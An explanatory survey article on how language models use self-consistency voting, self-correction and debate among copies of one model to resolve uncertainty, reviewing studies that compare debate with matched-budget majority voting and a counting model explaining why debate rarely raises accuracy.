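# Self-play and simulated internal debate as ways for language models to resolve uncertainty

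## What it means for a language model to argue with itself

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the same model will often give different answers to the same question. Internal debate is a family of methods that try to make use of this variation. One model argues every side of a question, and the answer it reaches this way replaces the one it would have given immediately. Researchers hope that objections will expose mistakes that a single line of reasoning would miss. A much simpler method is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Much of the research is about whether debate improves on this.

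In a debate between copies, several separate runs of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In role prompting, one model writes the parts of several characters, experts or opposing sides, sometimes with a judge who decides which answer is right. The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also take the form of a dialogue, with objections and replies. Self-play happens earlier, during training, when a model improves by playing against itself or setting itself tasks.

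### Why the same question gets different answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding. A sample is one answer drawn from the model. In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which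 slightly changes the sums.

Most current models write out some working before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, and a reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long trace, using reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely). Once there is a trace, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

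P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

There are too many traces to list, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling traces and counting how often each answer appears. The probability of the last few tokens is a poor substitute, because the trace has usually determined the answer by then. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model who the British head of state is. The model answers Queen Elizabeth if its working puts the current year at 2021, and King Charles if it puts the year at 2024. Once the model has written either year, its answer is close to certain. They found forking tokens of this kind in GPT-3.5 on a range of tasks, including at seemingly minor choices such as "that" or "who".

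*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the variation in a model's final answers reflects real sensitivity to each word and how much is chance. The researchers took reasoning traces from two models with 8 billion parameters each, restarted them at every token or sentence, and recorded the final answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. With few restarts per position, the mix of final answers appeared to change constantly along the trace. With hundreds, most of those changes disappeared and only a few abrupt shifts remained. The final answers from any given position behaved like independent random draws with fixed probabilities, and the error of the estimate shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. It is not yet known whether larger models and longer traces follow the same pattern.

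### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Suppose a model answers one question ten times. Six samples give answer A, three give B and one gives C.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so measuring it requires an answer key. Suppose a model answers A in six of ten samples and B in three. If A is right, a randomly chosen sample is right 60% of the time, and the most frequent answer is right. If B is right, a randomly chosen sample is right 30% of the time, and the most frequent answer is wrong.

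Consistency is how much the samples agree with one another. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) measure it as the share of samples that match the winning answer, which is 60% here. Counting the pairs of samples that agree would give a lower figure, 40% (18 of 45 pairs). Both figures stay the same even if B turns out to be right, because they measure only agreement.

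Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes it as whether a model's probabilities "match empirical frequencies". Measuring it takes many questions. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence in answer A because six out of ten samples chose it. Checking that figure requires, say, a hundred questions on which the leading answer also had six samples out of ten. The model is well calibrated at that level if the leading answer is right on about sixty of them, and overconfident if it is right on only forty.

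These three can easily change independently, and reports of success with internal debate do not always distinguish them. Suppose that, on each of the hundred questions, a round of argument moves all ten samples to the answer that was already most frequent. Consistency rises from 60% to 100%, but accuracy stays the same because the most frequent answers have not changed. If the model was well calibrated before, it is now badly overconfident, since its unanimous answers are wrong on forty of the hundred questions. Calibration can also improve without any change in the answers, as when a model lowers an inflated confidence figure.

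Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a model's consistency. If the model has a 60% chance of producing A, the share of A in a batch of ten will typically miss that figure by about 15 percentage points, and in a batch of forty by about 8. A small change in consistency after a debate may therefore be due to chance alone.

### Majority vote

The baseline for nearly everything that follows is majority vote, which Wang and colleagues introduced under the name self-consistency. Their procedure has three steps. They first prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning. They then draw a number of samples, m, in place of the single greedy answer. Last, they set the reasoning aside and keep the final answer that occurs most often:

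chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), for i = 1 to m

where the term 1(aᵢ = a) equals one when sample i gave answer a and zero otherwise. The idea behind it is that a problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, whereas mistakes tend to scatter. One of their examples concerns a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, the model's greedy answer subtracted 20 from 60 and left out the second stop. Two samples reached the correct 25 miles by different sums.

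With forty samples per question, the vote raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are obsolete, but some of the other findings bear on later debate methods. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, adjusted for length, gave PaLM 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. Answers that won a larger share of the vote were more often correct, so a narrow win is some warning of an unreliable answer.

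Voting among samples amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A wins outright in about 80% of votes with ten samples and more than 97% with forty. This improves accuracy if A is right, but if B is right, accuracy on that question falls from 30% towards zero as samples are added. Debate could in principle help here, because a minority answer with good reasons behind it could prevail, though so could one that is merely persuasive. Debate might also be useful for tasks such as essay writing, where voting doesn't work because it needs short final answers that can match.

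If three copies of a model each answer a question and then revise twice, they produce nine answers. Comparing their final answer with a single answer from one copy mostly measures the value of extra samples. A fair comparison is between the debate and a vote that may generate as many answers or tokens.

### What more thought can and cannot settle

More reasoning can resolve some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, and the model could find it from the question alone by spelling the word out letter by letter. They also asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. More reflection would not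 help a model that doesn't know the date. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones such as arithmetic.

More reasoning can correct the letter-counting mistake, but a majority vote over those ten trials would have failed because none of them produced the right answer. The model's reasoning has to change first, and an objection is meant to prompt that change.

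For the missing fact there is a theorem. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call the two situations compute-limited and information-limited. They consider any procedure that puts a series of queries to a fixed model, with no outside source, and computes a final answer from the replies. Writing c for the question, A for the true answer, p̂ for the trained model and R̂ for the final output, they show that

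I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The output cannot carry more information about the truth than the model already held. Longer traces and majority votes both fall under the theorem, and since each query may depend on earlier replies, so does a debate between copies. To put a number on it, suppose all 365 birthdays are equally likely and the training data held nothing about this one. Their bound then gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the copies argue. (The bound is loose. Blind guessing fails 364 times in 365.)

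Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 on factual questions without search. For most of them, longer thinking brought no consistent gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens for almost the same score. Several models also gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points with longer reasoning, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model moved from a tentative "maybe in 2005" to near-certainty as it added invented supporting details. This is a reason for concern about using a model's debate with itself to settle factual questions. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a search tool on a set of hard research questions, extra computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without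 the tool, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged.

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone, because a 6–3–1 split could come from a reasoning error or a poorly recalled fact.

### Second guesses in people

Psychologists tested a similar idea on people well before language models could argue. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked volunteers eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess alone, and mean squared error fell from 555 to 508. In a group that waited three weeks before guessing again, it fell from 542 to 447. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *Measuring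 the crowd within again* and confirmed the basic effect. Error fell from 589 to 541 when the second guess was immediate and from 517 to 467 when it came three weeks later, but they did not replicate the extra improvement over the first guess from waiting.

Averaging helps when two guesses are on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) therefore tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. One group simply guessed again, while the other had to assume that the first estimate was "off the mark", think of reasons why, and then guess again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 0.3% in the first group and 4.1% in the second.

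That advantage is disputed. White and Antonakis reanalysed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that the students without special instructions had repeated their first guess 20% of the time, which pulled that group's median gain towards zero. When they compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, both groups had improved by the same 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that the instruction was meant to move people off their first guess, but accepted that its advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. By their original measure, averaging with another student's guess did even better, cutting the error by 7.1%.

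## Copies of one model revise their answers after reading each other

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of debate between copies. Each copy answers the question, then reads the others' responses and revises its own for one or more rounds. The most frequent final answer becomes the group's answer.

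In one GSM8K problem, Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost $2 each, so she will spend $24. A copy that subtracts the absent guests and then also multiplies by 0.75 gets $18. If two copies answer $24 and one answers $18, the copy with $18 receives the full working of the other two in the next round. It may compare the methods and find its mistake, or it may switch because the other two agree. The final answer is $24 in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. If two copies had made the mistake, the same pressure would have pushed the third towards $18. The prompt asks each copy to answer again using the other solutions "as additional information", but doesn't ask it to look for faults.

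Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 revise their answers over two rounds, on about a hundred problems per task. Compared with a single answer, revision raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic, from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects. In short biographies of computer scientists, the share of correct facts rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. A majority vote among only three answers, without discussion, scored 81.0% on GSM8K, so voting alone gave half of the eight-point gain. The remaining four points are about the size of the standard error on a hundred problems.

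Accuracy on arithmetic kept rising with more copies, and with more rounds up to about four. Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. At other times the copies converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### The same debate against a larger vote

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts, the same version of GPT-3.5, three copies and two rounds. They used all 1,319 test problems instead of a hundred and matched the number of answers in the vote to the number generated in the debate.

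| Answers generated | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (single answer) | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

The full debate gained 6.3 points over a single answer, but a vote among three answers gained 5.8 points by itself. The six further answers that the copies wrote while revising added only half a point, while adding six more independent samples to the vote added 5.7. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of debate is better understood as another way to find the answer that samples agree on, using the model instead of a simple count.

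They also tested whether a model could improve its answer without reading another copy's. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. After two such reviews, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2. Accuracy fell most on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where a single review took GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options there often look relevant, and a request to find problems can push the model towards one of those options. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. After one review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K with the default prompt and 58.0% with a prompt that just asked it to verify its answer, both below its initial 62.0%.

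GPT-3.5 sometimes corrected itself. It made the $18 mistake on the gift-bag problem, found the error on review and changed its answer to $24. On another problem it correctly calculated that a month's yogurt cost $75, then wrote that it had made a mistake. On GSM8K it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key to stop revision once the answer was right. GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K this way. Another apparent gain came from a vague first prompt. In a writing task that required 20 to 30 given concepts, the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

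### What has changed since reasoning models arrived

The models in those experiments date from 2023, before developers began training models to write long reasoning traces. Models trained this way often review their steps before answering, so some of the revision that debate was meant to prompt now happens within a single sample. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models without this training could also recover from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning.

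Asking a model to revise its own answer also works better than it used to. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their answers without outside feedback. The models' average score rose on every benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. On these puzzles the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. A strong model may have less to gain. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point.

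These results overturn the general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning. They don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation, because Stav and colleagues compared two or three calls to a model with one and did not test voting among separate answers. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also found contrary evidence in small models, both reasoning and ordinary, where longer attempts at self-correction were associated with lower accuracy.

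A model might find another copy's answer easier to correct than its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models overlook errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors are presented as someone else's. On one set of maths problems, the models used words that signal a correction, such as "But" or "However", far more often in response to other people's errors. Despite this advantage, debate may be no better than solitary review in practice. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debates among identical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with copies that each reviewed their own work alone. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and their accuracy was comparable or worse.

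### Five copies on seven benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested equal-sized votes on one model and one set of maths problems. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, extended the comparison to seven benchmarks and three forms of discussion. In the decentralised form, every copy reads every other copy's last answer. In the sparse form, each copy reads the answers of only some of the others. In the centralised form, a central copy combines the answers and writes the update. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and then five of Llama 3.1-8B, for two, three or five rounds of revision.

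The vote counted only the five answers that the copies gave before any discussion. A decentralised debate with two rounds of revision generates fifteen answers, and one with five rounds generates thirty. The comparison therefore gives debate at least three times the budget. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the decentralised version of debate:

| Benchmark | Alone (%) | Debate, 2 rounds (%) | Debate, 5 rounds (%) | Vote (%) |
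|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 94.0 |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| MMLU Formal Logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two texts) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
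| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |

Two rounds of debate averaged 73.8%, the best of any debate with this model, but the vote beat that by three points. The lead came entirely from arithmetic, since over the other six benchmarks the two-round debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote averaged 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%, and the vote was still more than two points ahead when arithmetic was left out.

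Longer debates often reduced accuracy. When debates went from two rounds to five, Qwen's accuracy fell by nine points on arithmetic, five on GSM8K and eight on Formal Logic. Llama's fell from 78.7% to 74.6% on Professional Medicine but rose from 82.0% to 85.0% on arithmetic. The centralised version performed worst for both models, with a lower average accuracy than a single answer. With two rounds of centralised debate, Qwen scored 43.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for one copy working alone.

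Qwen scored higher with debate than with the vote on Professional Medicine and CommonsenseQA, under all three wirings and at every length. Its best debate scores were 81.6% against 79.4% for the vote on Professional Medicine, a difference of six questions out of 272, and 85.7% against 83.0% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of eight out of 300. Llama, however, scored higher with the vote than with any version of debate on both benchmarks. On HH-RLHF, Llama's debates scored up to 54.0% against 49.7% for the vote, but random guessing between the two options would score 50%.

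Choi and colleagues found much the same with larger models. On GSM8K, five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by voting and at best 94.0% by debate, and the two methods tied on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, debate led by 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, while voting tied or led slightly on three others. To explain these results, they prove that under idealised assumptions debate is a martingale, meaning that it leaves a copy's expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

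One of Choi and colleagues' checks casts doubt on earlier comparisons, including the original one. A scoring program has to find the final answer in a free-text solution, so they told the copies to write it in a fixed format. When they instead scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 67.0% for the vote and from 88.7% to 75.3% for the two-round debate. This put debate ahead of the vote, apparently because the older program missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Some of the benefit credited to debate may therefore have come from final answers that were easier for the program to find.

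### Twenty-three small models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models, including several reasoning models, using the same number of answers for each method. The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to 109 billion, of which 17 billion were active at a time. They chose small models partly because debate has little room to improve a frontier model that already gets nearly everything right. In the debate, three copies of a model answered and then revised twice, while the vote was among nine independent samples. In another version of the debate, each copy received an eccentric persona, such as a Zen master or a pirate captain. Each of the four tasks had 100 questions.

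| Task | Alone (%) | Nine-sample vote (%) | Debate (%) | Debate with personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer wherever there was room to improve. The only statistically significant difference between debate and the vote was on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Personas lowered the average score.

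The results behind these averages varied considerably. Debate scored higher than the vote in 23 of the 92 model-task pairs and lower in 40. The other 29 were ties, mostly on arithmetic problems that both methods solved reliably. On MMLU, debate led for 12 of the 23 models and the vote for only seven, but some of the vote's wins were larger, including one of ten points with VibeThinker-1.5B.

Debate's most convincing win over voting was on word problems with Mistral-7B, one of the weaker models. On GSM8K it scored 43% alone, 40% by vote and 55% after debate. On a version of the test with the details of each problem changed, the scores were 27%, 29% and 52%. On pure arithmetic, however, it scored 9% after debate and 18% by vote. Phi-4-mini had a larger win on arithmetic, with 96% after debate and 67% by vote, but that result looks less trustworthy. The model also scored 96% alone, and a vote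 over samples as good as that single answer could not be so much less accurate, so the sampling or scoring probably differed.

Copies changed wrong answers to right ones more often (7.6% of cases) than right answers to wrong ones (4.0%). When the majority of the first answers was wrong, teams of identical copies overturned it 42.9% of the time. But sampling the same number of answers independently worked equally well. Almost all the benefit of revision came early. In ten teams that mixed different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one round of revision, and was 87.0% after four.

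Teams that mix different models fall outside internal debate, but they test whether copies of one model are too similar to learn from each other. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models with the same number of answers. In teams made up entirely of strong models, debate scored 0.4 points higher than the vote. There were 20 comparisons, each for one type of team on one task, and debate had a significant lead in only one. That lead was 2.8 points on MMLU, in five-member teams drawn from four models, with the weakest appearing twice.

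Biographies have no single final answer to count, so Ferreira and colleagues had other models check each claim against a reference article. Of the claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the article, 54.6% were correct in biographies written by a model working alone, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% when the claims from nine independent biographies were pooled. Pooling partly explains why the last figure is so high, and that figure doesn't describe any single finished biography.

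### Why the budget has to be equal

Debate produces several answers, so comparing it with a single answer measures the effect of extra attempts as well as discussion. In the results from Huang and colleagues, debate scored 6.3 points higher than a single answer but 5.2 points lower than a vote among as many answers as the debate produced.

Debate takes more compute than independent sampling for the same number of answers, because the copies also have to read each other's answers. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total. It also took 1.6 times as long, because each round has to wait for the one before, while independent samples can run at the same time.

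Reading can also crowd out thinking. A model can handle only so much text at once, and Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, analysed debates in which reading and writing share one fixed window of tokens. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each message from another copy takes m and fixed instructions take c, then each of n copies has this many tokens left to reason with:

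g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

Suppose a model has a context window of 2,000 tokens, the question takes up 100, the instructions take up 50, and each message from another copy takes up 300. A copy that reads no messages has 1,850 tokens left for its own reasoning. If it reads a message from every other copy, it has 1,250 left in a group of three and only 350 in a group of six, which may be too few to finish a solution.

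More copies still mean more votes, but with diminishing returns, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. If ρ is 0.2, nine copies are worth about three and a half independent votes, and no number of copies is worth more than five. The best group size balances these extra votes against the lost room to reason. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a tight window, their model put it at about five copies, and predicted that accuracy would collapse at eight.

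They then compared debate with voting at 980 combinations of window and group size, across five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap was widest in small windows and almost disappeared in large ones, so much of debate's disadvantage here came from the window space used to read other copies' answers. They note that Wunderlich and colleagues found debate ahead when each copy had its own window.

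Reasoning models make such limits easy to hit by accident, because their traces are so long. In the runs by Ferreira and colleagues, the growing transcript filled the context window of five models, which then returned empty final answers that the scoring program marked wrong. Debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points when the affected runs were given a larger window. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate initially led by 3.2 points across the 23 models, but a cap of 4,096 tokens was cutting some models off mid-reasoning. The cap lowered the vote's score more, because copies in a debate could borrow from each other's answers and finish sooner. With the full allowance, the vote scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

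### When reading other answers helps

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared the methods on open models at matched budgets and found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out. Debate may therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, and how many of the first samples are correct seems to matter a great deal.

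*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested a simpler procedure than debate. A model read four partial solutions to a problem, each cut off at its first answer, and then wrote its own solution. When at least two of the four were right, a plain vote scored 96.0% and the model's new solution 88.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When only one was right, the vote scored 15.6% and the new solution 67.2%. A lone correct solution usually loses a vote, but a model that reads it can recognise that it is better or use part of it.

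If both differences are real, reading the other copies' answers raises the score by about 52 points on questions with one correct solution and lowers it by about seven on questions with more than one. It would raise the overall score if more than roughly one in eight of these questions had only one correct solution. Such questions are likely to be rare on easy benchmarks.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that combines reading with voting. The model writes a pool of solutions, reads small random subsets of them, and writes an improved solution for each subset. The new solutions replace the old pool, and the process repeats. At the end, the program takes a majority vote or picks one solution at random. Having the model read even two solutions at a time worked significantly better than having it refine a single solution.

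## Why discussion among identical copies need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why debate performs poorly compared with a vote. Each copy in the model counts every answer it reads as one more vote for that answer, regardless of the reasons given. On average, such a copy is just as likely to be right after a round of discussion as before it. Real copies read reasons as well as answers, so how well the model explains their debates depends on how closely they resemble the copies in it.

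### Beliefs as counts

Suppose a question has K possible answers. Each copy has a belief vector of K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, one for each answer. To answer the question, the copy first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the copy's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness of sampling. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of an answer is its share of the total:

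P(answer = k) = αₖ / (α₁ + … + α_K)

A belief of (3, 2), with the right answer listed first, gives that answer a probability of 0.6. So does (30, 20), but the larger numbers represent a firmer belief. A copy adds one to the matching entry for each answer it reads. If it reads five answers and four are right, (3, 2) becomes (7, 3) and the probability rises to 0.7, while (30, 20) becomes (34, 21) and the probability rises only to 0.62.

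This is the correct way to update if the answers are independent draws from the probabilities that the copy is trying to estimate. However, the copy learns how often copies of the model give each answer, not which answer is true.

### Why the expected belief stays the same

Let p be a copy's belief in the right answer, S the total of its belief vector and n the number of answers it reads, including its own. The entry for the right answer is then S × p. If the copies it reads have an average belief of p̄, about n × p̄ of their answers will be right, so the expected belief after the round is

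E[new p] = (S × p + n × p̄) / (S + n)

When p̄ equals p, the numerator is (S + n) × p, so the expected new belief is p and the belief is a martingale. It may still rise or fall in any one debate.

The mean-belief condition is that p̄ equals p. Identical copies that all read one another always meet it, because they start with the same belief and add the same counts. A copy that rereads only its own answers also meets it, so in this model, reviewing alone produces no average gain either.

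The condition can fail when copies read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues describe three copies in a line, each starting with a belief of 0.5. If only the first copy answers correctly, the beliefs after one round are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle copy reads all three, whose average belief is 0.383, so its belief should fall slightly in the next round. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover sparse debates. However, Choi and colleagues found that in six rounds of sparse debate on Formal Logic, no round changed average accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points.

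### What discussion does to the vote

The theorem concerns the belief of a single copy, but the group's answer comes from a vote. Take five copies with a belief of (3, 2). If they answer independently, each is right 60% of the time and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Now let every copy read all five answers, add them to its belief and answer again. The result depends on how many of the first five answers were right:

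| Right answers among the first five | Chance of this (%) | New belief of every copy | Chance that the new vote is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 0.6 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 0.7 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 94.2 |

Weighting each row by its chance gives an average belief of 0.6, as the theorem requires. But the new vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The same five answers moved every copy in the same direction, so the copies now tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote is worse at correcting.

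The loss is small, and it becomes a small gain when the copies lean towards the wrong answer. With a belief of (2, 3), the vote is right 31.7% of the time before discussion and 33.3% after. The larger drawback is that discussion takes the place of more independent samples. The debate generated ten answers. If the copies lean towards the right answer, a vote among ten independent answers, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 73.3% of the time.

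The formula for effective votes, n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)), converts this damage into a loss of voters. In the example, the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.05 during the discussion, so the five copies become equivalent to 5 / 1.2, or about 4.2, independent voters. That fits their accuracy of 66.7%, which lies between the 64.8% of three independent voters and the 68.3% of five.

*TRACE* (2026) credits this approximation to Ladha (1992) and concludes that a debate among copies of one model approximates a single agent. This conclusion follows only if the correlation is close to one. In the worked example, the five copies would still be equivalent to about 3.4 voters, however long they talked.

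Real copies can lose far more of their independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control group, the copies revised their answers just as many times without seeing each other's. On questions where the first answers differed, three debating copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that revised alone. The control figure is also below three, partly because some questions are hard for every copy. About 94% to 99% of the debating groups that started divided were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% in the control group. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar loss of disagreement after a single round among panels of models judging whether code was correct.

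In the shorter, three-round debates of Batra and colleagues, groups that split two to one and then became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the three first answers for Qwen and Gemma, though it generated twelve answers in all. For Llama, it was 0.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after each model revised its answer alone.

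### How well the counting model fits

Choi and colleagues tested their theorem by averaging the accuracy of the five copies in each round, before any vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average on Professional Medicine was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, and on CommonsenseQA it rose from 82.3% to 83.4%. They call the curves essentially flat, but the average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on Formal Logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K.

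The first-round averages were also surprisingly low on some tasks, at 77.4% on GSM8K and 54.0% on arithmetic, whereas a copy working alone scored 87.1% and 81.4%. The counting model does not explain these drops. It accounts for copies making the same mistakes but not for discussion making each copy less accurate, so it may overestimate how well debate works on some tasks.

Average accuracy can stay flat during a debate because the copies' changes of answer cancel out, or because the copies keep their answers. In the counting model, copies change their answers often, and the changes cancel out. A copy with a belief of (3, 2) that reads five answers has a 43% chance of changing its own in the next round. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found much less change in committees of two or three recent models, including some committees that used the same model for every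 member. The committees debated 50 opinion questions, and a member's last choice matched its first in more than 92% of comparisons. The models may have held firm opinions from the start, and the study could not measure accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

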